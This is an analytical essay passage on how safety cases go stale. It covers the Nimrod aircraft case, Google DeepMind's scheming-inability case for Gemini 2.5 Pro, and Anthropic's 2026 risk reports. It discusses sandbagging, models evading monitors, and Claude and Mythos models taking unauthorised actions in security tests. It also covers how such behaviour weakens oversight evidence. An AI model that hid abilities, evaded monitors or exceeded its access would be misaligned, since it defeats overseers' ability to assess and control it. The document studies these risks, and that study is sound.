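Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

The reviewer declares an effect if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The chance of a false positive is 5% at any one update, but the chance of at least one false positive grows to 8.3% after two trials, 14.2% after five, 19.3% after ten and 24.8% after twenty. It would grow faster if each test used only new data, but each update reuses the earlier trials, so the results tend to agree. *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* points out that a false positive will eventually occur if the updates never stop.

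Sequential methods correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. They can use the same stricter threshold every time, or start with an extremely strict threshold and relax it later, when the data are more complete. The table shows the thresholds that keep the total risk at 5% over five planned looks.

| Trials so far | Chance of a false positive by now, testing at 5% each time | Same threshold at every look | Threshold that starts strict |
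|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Trial sequential analysis, a common method for meta-analyses, works like the last column. Reviewers calculate the total number of patients needed to detect a worthwhile effect, then set the threshold according to what fraction of that number they have reached. Many ordinary meta-analyses would fail such a test. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* cites a study of meta-analyses in anaesthesia in which only 32% kept the risk of a false positive below 5%.

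The correction delays some good treatments. If a drug works and the combined p-value after two trials is 0.3%, which would easily pass an ordinary test, a panel that uses the last column still has to wait for a third trial. The calculation also assumes that the results don't influence whether anyone runs another trial. But a promising meta-analysis may attract more trials and an unpromising one may discourage them, a problem that *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* examines.

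Statisticians disagree about when to correct. If a review only presents the best current estimate, and readers know that it may change, the usual methods may be enough. The case for correcting is much stronger when a significant result triggers a new recommendation. The harm from a false positive then depends on whether the panel reverses the recommendation when better evidence arrives, and panels don't always do so. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* looked at intensive-care treatments that had seemed to save lives in a trial at one hospital. Guideline panels had endorsed seven of the treatments that researchers later tested at several hospitals. The panels dropped two but went on suggesting the other five after the larger trials had found no clear effect on deaths.

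### Whether living documents lead to better decisions

Some evidence suggests that guidelines in general improve care. *Appraisal Tools for Clinical Practice Guidelines* cites a review of 235 studies, 86.6% of which reported improvements, though the studies were of low quality. This doesn't show that a guideline updated every month improves care more than one updated every few years.

In *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024) evaluated Australia's stroke guidelines, which were among the first to become living documents. Among the users who answered, 69% said they trusted the guidelines more than the earlier static versions, and 66% said they were more likely to follow them. But only 178 of the 18,240 people on the mailing list answered any of the questions, and they were probably the keenest users. The number of online visitors tripled between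 2016 and 2020, but some of that growth may have come from a new edition released in September 2017, before the living pilot began in 2018. Page views rose fourfold in the three months after that release.

Prospective users of a living guideline for schizophrenia also responded positively in the survey reported in *Conventional and living guideline for schizophrenia*, but they were judging screenshots because the guideline did not yet exist. Neither study compared patient outcomes under living and static guidelines.

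The dexamethasone case can't settle the question either, because doctors who read the news on 16 June knew about the drug before any panel had met, and Britain's chief medical officers advised hospitals to consider it that same day. A fairer test would randomly assign some recommendations to monthly surveillance and others to the usual schedule, and measure how soon doctors changed their prescriptions after an important trial. It would need to cover many recommendations, because in most months the evidence for any one of them would not change.

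## Safety cases for the Nimrod aircraft and for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A safety case, like a living guideline, needs maintenance from the start of development until the system goes out of use, but it is tempting to stop maintaining it once it is signed. Britain's Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, in March 2005 without taking account of a warning from four months earlier. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 and set only a loose limit on how long it would remain valid. Both cases also had serious weaknesses from the start that a rule about updating would not necessarily have exposed.

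### How the Nimrod case came to be signed

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described the cause as purely technical, with leaked fuel igniting on an exposed hot pipe. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary of the findings.

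The aircraft's makers had created the danger in stages. In about 1969 they fitted a duct that carried hot air between the engines. In about 1979 they added a cooling pack with its own hot duct, and in about 1989 they installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks, and caught fire on the hot ducting there.

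Regulations from September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, though work on the Nimrod's had already begun. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's makers, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team the last. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

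BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot ducting, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had completed the work. QinetiQ signed off the safety case without having read any of BAE's reports. The project team then graded the remaining hazards itself and marked H73 "tolerable".

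Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flying behind it was safe anyway, so they treated the case as paperwork. They were also short of time and money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his report, describes a logistics organisation trying to cut its output costs by 20% while the Nimrods took on more work over Iraq and Afghanistan. Inspectors warned in 1998 that the fleet was attempting its old level of activity with far fewer people, but officials dismissed this as "crew-room level" comment. George Baber, the RAF officer who led the project team, told the inquiry that he had felt abandoned after the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him.

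### The duct that failed in November 2004

On 22 November 2004, a post-flight check on another Nimrod, XV227, found that part of its cooling-pack duct had failed. A defence minister gave Parliament the details in June 2007, in an answer that Da4orce copied to an aviation forum (*Nimrod Information*). The RAF unit's inquiry found that corrosion had pitted and cracked the metal. The lack of a maintenance policy had contributed, according to an extract from the inquiry's report that Tappers Dad posted in *Nimrod Information*. The aircraft had no leak warning for the ruptured duct, or for another hot-air duct where it crossed the bomb bay. The investigators warned operators of ageing aircraft that parts nobody had been inspecting could fail.

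The ministry replaced every duct of the type that had ruptured, but it rejected the inquiry's recommendation to fit leak warnings. In another post in *Nimrod Information*, officials explained that the failure was an isolated incident in the only duct where a leak would go undetected. The original duct had lasted 25 years without a fault, so they expected its replacement to outlast the aircraft. This was a fair argument about the new ducts, but it did not show that other hot ducts of the same age or older were safe. The claim that only one duct lacked leak detection also conflicts with the inquiry's report, which had named a second duct without a warning system.

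The safety case was still about four months from completion, so the project team could have considered the failure without reopening a finished document. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that nobody considered what the incident meant for the fleet or for the safety case. This is slightly overstated for the fleet, since the ministry replaced the ducts, but nothing suggests that anyone revisited the safety case. The Nimrods flew for another 21 months with H73 marked as tolerable.

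Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a "wake up call", though it did not show how XV230 would catch fire. Of the three possible sources of fuel he identified, damage from a ruptured duct was by far the least likely. But the incident was a reason to look again at the places where hot ducts ran near fuel, and an engineer who did so might also have noticed what would happen if fuel overflowed there.

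### Defects and staleness in the Nimrod case

Baber told the inquest in 2008 that the team would not have passed the aircraft as safe if it had known what it had since learned, according to a BBC report copied into *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. Like the bus company's engineer, he had reason to prefer that explanation, but Haddon-Cave did not accept it. The ducting and refuelling equipment had been in place for at least fifteen years by 2004, and Haddon-Cave concluded that people working with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk, which means the grade given to H73 was wrong from the start.

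Other parts of the case did become stale. The duct failure was new evidence about how hot ducts age. The RAF was using the aircraft more intensively, and delays to its replacement pushed its retirement beyond the planned date of 2006, so old parts had to last longer. An engineer would call these material changes, but the safety case gave people little to compare them with. BAE Systems had never properly assessed H73, so the case stated no rate of duct failure that the rupture on XV227 could contradict.

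Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry write its safety cases in-house, make them shorter and more relevant, and call them "risk cases" to discourage complacency. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry later reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases.

### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

AI researchers use "scheming" for a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm through scheming, even if it had such aims. They therefore did not have to prove that it had none, which would have been harder.

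They focused on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight without being caught. Situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself, one's surroundings and how one is being used. Their argument has this form:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
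3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

They supported the first step with threat modelling (working out how an attack could happen) and other researchers' published work. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. For the second step, they ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and none of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either.

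The argument has some redundancy, because the second step fails only if the model has both abilities. Its value depends on how closely the two abilities are linked. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the first step is wrong, and a 10% chance that the tests missed each ability. If the two misses are independent, the chance that the argument fails is at most 2% + (10% × 10%), or 3%. If a single cause would produce both misses, it could be as high as 12%. A single cause is plausible, because a model might deliberately do badly on every test, which researchers call sandbagging, or its general reasoning might improve and raise both abilities.

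### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is a detailed critique by six reviewers. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They had much less contact with the developer than METR, a research organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk reports. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the safety case authors' natural wish to show that it was.

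They praised the clear argument and Google DeepMind's decision to release its tests, but they could not tell exactly what the case covered. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they used their own definition, which included losses of over $1 billion or more than 100 deaths from one incident. The case concerned "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. They also could not tell whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and the software that lets a model act in several steps.

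The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost perhaps $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Only CrowdStrike's loss meets the reviewers' own threshold. Both failures were accidents, and causing one deliberately might be harder than these examples suggest, but they still count against the claim that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the most skilled.

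In the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on Google DeepMind's particular tasks. But the results only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacked those abilities in actual use, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging.

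Sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, makes a failed test weaker evidence that the ability is absent. Suppose a model without stealth fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with stealth that tries its best fails 10% of the time. Failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the ability is absent. If a capable model would hide its ability often enough to fail half the time, the ratio drops to 1.9. After a failure, someone who was 90% sure that the ability was absent would become 99% sure in the first case, but only 94% sure in the second. The reviewers tried putting numbers on the real evidence and found this useful for their own thinking, but the estimates were too subjective to publish.

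They were also unsure whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. Google DeepMind cited it in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a public description of the model and its test results, but readers of the card could not have known whether anyone had relied on the case. The company's safety framework of September 2025 called its approach to misalignment exploratory. Google had also released an experimental version of the model to the public in March 2025, more than a month before the paper appeared, which adds to the doubt. If nobody relied on the case when releasing the model, it was not a decision document and its ageing mattered less.

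It may be unfair to judge the paper as a case for deployment, as these criticisms do, if Google DeepMind meant it as research. The reviewers acknowledged this distinction and blamed the gaps on an immature field rather than on one company. Bloomfield also helped create the review method that the reviewers used and judged successful. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but it does not appear to have published a reply.

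### How long the case would hold

Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold in the near future. According to Barrett and colleagues, Phuong and colleagues limited it to "immediate successors" within four months. The safety case therefore had a rough end date, but nobody had tied that date to anything measurable or said what observation would end the case sooner.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card contained a related assumption. A critical capability level is the point at which Google DeepMind thinks a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and the company sets an alert threshold below each one. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level.

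This works only if progress is slow enough, so it depends on the company's estimate of how fast ability will rise. Suppose ability is scored from 0 to 100, with the alert threshold at 60, the critical level at 80, and tests every four months. A model that scores just under 60 will stay below 80 until the next test if ability rises by less than five points a month. If a new training method raises it by seven points a month, the score will be almost 88 at the next test.

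The reviewers' main worry was that Google DeepMind was working to speed up this progress. A useful assistant has to understand its situation, make plans and guess what other people know. These abilities would also help a scheming model. Boeing could have left MCAS as it was, but an AI company cannot easily stop improving the abilities that a case like this depends on.

In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, Google DeepMind reported success rates of almost 100% on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model was inconsistent on the other situational awareness tests, and its stealth results were similar to its predecessor's. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the alert threshold. The argument's conclusion could therefore still hold, but it depended more on the stealth tests than it had a year earlier.

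Barrett and colleagues proposed that every safety case should have revision triggers, including an update to the model, a jump in its abilities during continuous testing, a change in where or how people use it, and new information about threats. The developer should also state the model version, setting and range of measured abilities for which the case is valid. Staff should collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and use them to update the risk assessment. On the Nimrod, the extra work over Iraq and Afghanistan would have counted as a change of use, and the ruptured duct was the kind of incident that staff should report under this proposal.

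Outside review is slow compared with how long these safety cases stay valid. Three months of part-time work would take up most of a four-month validity period, and the critique of the Gemini case appeared about eleven months after the case did. A quicker first look might catch many of the important problems. The reviewers noticed several of the main ones in their initial reading, and wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

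### Writing down the doubts

Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed the reviewers' method, Assurance 2.0. Its users break a safety case into claims, the arguments that connect them and the evidence beneath them. They search for defeaters and attach each one to the part of the case it threatens. The case's authors must either answer each defeater or assess the remaining risk and explain why they accept it. The aim is a conclusion that no credible remaining doubt could overturn.

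Under this method, someone would have attached the XV227 rupture to H73, and the project team would have had to explain why the hazard was still tolerable, not just order new ducts. The reviewers annotated Google DeepMind's argument this way. Phuong and colleagues had already listed several defeaters themselves, but had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why it was acceptable.

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. In the first, they objected to using tests to prove that the model is unable to do something. In the second, they objected to relying on human oversight, because people tire, trust machines too readily and cannot read everything a fast model produces. In the third, they argued that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about how the company develops and manages it.

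A list of defeaters also goes stale if people add to it only during reviews. Somebody still has to notice new facts between reviews.

### Tying claims to measurements

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to automate some of this noticing. They combined two methods from self-driving cars. Engineers write the safety argument in a form that software can check against the current state of the system, and they link claims to safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends such indicators. The researchers demonstrated their approach on a template for arguing that a model lacks the skills for a serious cyberattack. They described it as only partly automated and suggested ways for companies to connect it to their decisions.

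As a hypothetical example of an indicator, suppose a safety case like Gemini's contains the claim "The model rarely evades the monitor that checks its work." At signing, the model evades the monitor in 6 out of 100 attempts. The developer repeats the test every Monday, with the model using whatever tools staff currently give it, and plans to reopen the claim if there are 15 or more evasions.

In the ninth week the model evades the monitor 19 times. The software marks the claim as unsupported and traces which other claims depend on it. The claim that the model lacks stealth is now in doubt. The claim that it lacks at least one of stealth and situational awareness still holds for now, because the awareness results have not changed, but it has lost half its support. An engineer named in the case has three days to repeat the test and read the records. She finds that the test is sound and that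 the change followed the addition of a long-term memory tool the previous week. She reopens the claim, records the memory tool as a defeater and notifies the manager who approved the model's use. Under a rule agreed at signing, staff work without the memory tool until he decides.

The choice of 15 is a compromise. Weekly testing, like repeated meta-analysis, creates many opportunities for a false alarm by chance. The table shows the results for other numbers, assuming each attempt is independent.

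| Evasions in 100 that reopen the claim | Chance of a false alarm within a year if the true rate stays at 6% | Chance that one weekly test catches a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58% | 99% |
| 15 | 5% | 92% |
| 18 | 0.1% | 73% |

Gradual change is harder to catch. If the true rate rises only to 10%, each weekly test has about a 7% chance of finding at least 15 evasions, so the developer would need nine or ten weeks to have an even chance of noticing. The developer could look at the trend over several weeks as well as each Monday's result.

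The RAF could have used comparable indicators. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod's managers for not tracking trends in fuel leaks or analysing past duct failures. Either could have drawn attention to the hazard. But an indicator helps only if it is linked to a sound claim, and Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first version of the argument must still be correct, particularly for the most severe risks. The indicator would also stay low as the danger grew if the model were sandbagging.

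### Objections from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI developers misunderstand the purpose of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases start too late, because researchers train a model, test it and only then explain why it seems safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. An AI developer working in the same way would start the case before training, record the choices that reduce hazards, and keep the case up to date until the model is retired.

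They warn that a case written only to justify a release can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what everyone already wants to do. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, came more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service, when no one could redesign it cheaply and its long record encouraged people to assume it was safe. The developer of a newly trained model has also spent heavily on it by the time the tests begin.

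Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. An author who has to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This describes the practice at its best. The Nimrod safety case came out of a well-established tradition of safety engineering and was still bad, so AI developers will need more than the right principles. They could start by having reviewers read the underlying reports, which QinetiQ did not do for the Nimrod.

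### Models that learn during use

These remedies all work best when the system being assessed does not change between revisions. Google DeepMind's case covered a model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, were fixed. A model that keeps learning from its work changes every day, and one that stores memories can behave differently for each user even if its weights are fixed. A boundary based on the version number is then of little use, because each copy is in effect its own version.

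A rule that restarts the assessment after every change would fail for the reason given in the bus company example. If material changes arrive at random, once a day on average, and a full assessment takes a week, the same formula gives an expected wait of three years before a week passes without a change. By then, the assessed model would have been out of use for a long time.

Testing a sample of copies takes less work than testing them all, but it can miss rare problems. If one copy in 500 has learned to evade its monitor, a random sample of 50 has less than a 10% chance of including such a copy, and the developer would have to test about 1,500 to have a 95% chance. If all copies share what they learn, the developer can test them all by testing one, but a dangerous lesson would also reach every copy at once.

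The developer could instead limit how much a model may learn between tests. The developer might hold new memories in a separate store, test the model with them each week, and release them only if the results stay within the boundaries of the safety case. Engineers could then go back to assessing fixed versions. Users would wait up to a week for the model to remember what they had taught it, and a competitor that skipped the test would have a more convenient product.

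## Anthropic's risk reports in 2026

Google DeepMind expected its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for about four months. Anthropic's policy since February 2026 has instead been to publish a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis whenever a new model is much more capable or dangerous than earlier ones. A report can still be out of date by the time it is published. The August report had an evidence cut-off of 15 July and appeared on 14 August, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in between, on 24 July.

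### What the reports are for

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of its tests, with each new model. A Risk Report comes out less often and covers the whole company, including its safeguards and the models that only its staff use. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and rated four risks. It called the risk of sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty.

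Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out who uses these ratings. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

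Many of the decisions come before the report, however. In February Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment "to date" passed a cost-benefit test. It had also launched Claude Opus 4.6 before publishing its sabotage report on that model. But a developer can withdraw a model or strengthen its safeguards at any time, so the reports still matter to the decision to keep a model in use.

Before its 2026 reports, Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on sabotage that relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when it finished the main draft and sent it for review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks later, on 28 October. Anthropic was already trying to define how far its report applied, claiming that the conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope.

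### The schedule and the conditions for earlier updates

Anthropic once had a revision trigger based on measurement. From October 2024, its policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures the resources behind a model and includes efficiency gains, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The six-month limit replaced a three-month one because staff had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of better ones. Anthropic (2026) also records that it finished one round of tests three days late.

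Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports. Its rules for the reports relied on the calendar and on Anthropic's judgement that a model was "significantly" more capable, and set no number for how much a model had to change. Anthropic amended the policy in April (twice), May and July. The table compares the February and July rules for Risk Reports.

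| | Version 3.0 (24 February) | Version 3.4 (8 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interval | 3–6 months | 3–6 months |
| Public models a report must cover | All those deployed when Anthropic publishes it | All those deployed on a coverage date up to 30 days earlier |
| New public model that needs an earlier analysis | One significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report | One significantly more capable than all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed in any public document |
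| Internal model that needs an analysis within 30 days | One that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models | One that Anthropic determines could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly above those of all models it has publicly analysed |

The coverage date is an evidence cut-off. Anthropic may include later facts but doesn't promise to include all of them. It said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which is hard if staff have to work in last-minute changes. This is a reasonable way to avoid endless revision, but it means people may rely on old facts. If a report has a coverage date 30 days before publication and the next report appears six months after publication, the facts will be about seven months old by then.

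The change in the third row is less obvious. Suppose Anthropic scored capability from 0 to 100 and treated a rise of ten points as significant. It covers a model scoring 50 in a Risk Report, then releases models scoring 58 and 66. Under the February rule, the model scoring 66 needs a new analysis because it is 16 points above the one in the report. Under the July rule, if Anthropic chose to analyse the risks of the model scoring 58 in its system card, the model scoring 66 doesn't need a new analysis because it is eight points above the last model analysed. The new rule avoids repeating work, but after a series of small increases, the company's models could be much more capable than the one covered in its last full report. In practice, Anthropic may well analyse each model anyway, since it publishes a system card with every release.

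Both versions let Anthropic decide whether a model is significantly more capable or dangerous. For an internal model, the 30 days start when Anthropic decides that it is, not when staff start using it. Boeing's engineers had similar discretion in 2016 when they decided that a stronger MCAS was not a greater hazard.

### What each document covered and what came after

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 came out two weeks before version 3.0 of the company's policy took effect. The older policy required such a report only for models that had crossed a certain threshold in AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had, so it had promised to write the reports regardless. The Risk Report followed later that month. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview, the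 company's most capable model that spring, which only a small group of outside customers could use. The August report covered the whole company again.

| Document | Published | Evidence cut-off | Models covered | A later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February | Policy set no coverage date | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April (limited) |
| First Risk Report | February | Policy required all public models at publication | All Claude models, chiefly Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April (limited) |
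| Update on Mythos Preview | 7 April, amended 10 April | Policy set no coverage date | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June |
| Second Risk Report | 14 August | 15 July | Public models on 15 July and some internal ones | Opus 5, 24 July |

The dates for August come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The coverage date was exactly 30 days before publication, the longest gap the policy allows. Opus 5 came out nine days after the coverage date. Under version 3.0 of the policy, any report published on 14 August would have had to cover it. The July amendment, which took effect only a week before the coverage date, removed that requirement.

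The release of Opus 5 doesn't by itself make the August report stale, because the conclusions could stand if Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. The report also went beyond publicly available models by disclosing Model 2, an unreleased internal model. But the policy would let Anthropic leave Opus 5 out of a Risk Report until 14 February 2027, almost seven months after its release, unless the model was capable enough to need a separate analysis.

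Two announcements in the same 30 days may matter more than the new model. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own test. These events bear directly on whether models misbehave in high-stakes settings, but the report published on 14 August did not have to address them because its coverage date was 15 July. Anthropic was still analysing both on 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

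The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. That seems right for a company that can release a new model and disclose several incidents within a month. Anthropic could keep the cut-off and add a dated page at the front listing later events and whether each one changed a rating.

### An argument that Anthropic limited in advance

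The Mythos Preview update is the best example of the process working. In February, Anthropic argued, among other things, that Opus 4.6 closely resembled Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without seeing signs of hidden, dangerous goals. Anthropic warned at the time that it couldn't use this argument for every future model, because the argument depended on the earlier model being similar in training and not dramatically less capable.

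Eight weeks later, that condition had weakened. Anthropic acknowledged in the update that the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases, and gave the argument less weight. It also reported that staff let Mythos Preview work more autonomously than any earlier model, and that it was better at working around restrictions. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

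Anthropic did somewhat better than the bus company's engineer. It named the assumption its assessment depended on and said what would undermine it, although it gave no figure for how large a difference in capability would count as dramatic. The update also has a section on observations that could change the assessment.

### METR's two reviews of the section on automated research

METR reviewed the part of the February Risk Report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer show how close it was to the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within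 three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so only 15 of the 16 had put the chance below 50%.

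METR began its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two finished versions on 27 April. The original version assessed Anthropic's text as it stood that day. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the account of the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, and therefore removed one significant criticism and one minor one.

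METR (2026) published both versions of its review on 8 May, while it still expected Anthropic to change the public text. It advised people to refer to the original review and promised another if the published changes materially affected its opinions. This was sensible because METR had assessed wording in the updated review that Anthropic had yet to publish. METR (2026) had also reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report twice in March, first the text dated 11 February and then a revision dated 3 March.

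The missing answer made little statistical difference. If the employees had been a random sample of the company's researchers, 16 identical answers would have been consistent with up to 17% of their colleagues disagreeing, at the 95% confidence level, and 15 answers with up to 18%. The correction mattered because Anthropic had described its main evidence inaccurately.

METR's more serious criticisms are the same in both versions. The lowest answer on the survey covered everything from 0 to 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, even though 40% is not very low. METR's earlier experiments had also made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results, though METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.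 Anthropic had also concentrated on full automation, although models that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could already speed up research dangerously.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that were not in the report. By late April it had results from its own tests, and people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. The February section was weakly supported when Anthropic published it, and later evidence made its conclusion more credible, whereas a stale document usually becomes less credible as evidence changes.

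The review also went out of date quickly. As METR pointed out, it applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. It took nine weeks from start to publication, which is fast compared with the outside review of the Gemini safety case, but Anthropic had already published its analysis of a newer model, Mythos Preview, 20 days before METR finished.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, although it let METR say publicly that a review was under way. It used neither the veto nor its right to redact sensitive passages. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, which would be better because a company has the most reason to use a veto when a review criticizes it most.

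### Written reasoning exposed to training rewards

Anthropic also had to deal with a training fault that accidentally exposed models' written reasoning to the system that assigns rewards. Models like Claude can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of deception or bad intentions. Training rewards a model for good results, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. If the reward system also has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, even if nobody intended this. The reasoning is then weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

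Anthropic disclosed in the opening summary of its April update that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think they created significant safety risks for a model of that ability, but it considered its standard of rigour too low for more capable ones. The summary doesn't say when each error was found, and "during development" could mean before or after the February reports. A fault that affected Opus 4.6 would have made those reports stale if Anthropic discovered it in March, but defective from the start if Anthropic already knew of it when it wrote them.

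Two parts of the February case depended most on Opus 4.6's written reasoning being a fair record of its thinking. Anthropic argued that there was "little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk", meaning that training had not spoiled the measures it used to judge the model's behaviour. It also argued that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, partly by assessing how faithful the written reasoning was. The arguments from experience with earlier models and from the model's limited abilities depended less on that reasoning. In April the heading on contamination no longer included the words "little significant".

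A calculation with invented numbers suggests why a rating might stay the same after such a discovery. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that reading its reasoning would reveal them 80% of the time. If staff find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If exposure to rewards cuts the 80% to 40%, the chance falls only to about 3%. The risk is then three times as high as the company thought, but a person might reasonably call both figures "very low". The actual effect depends on how much training the fault affected.

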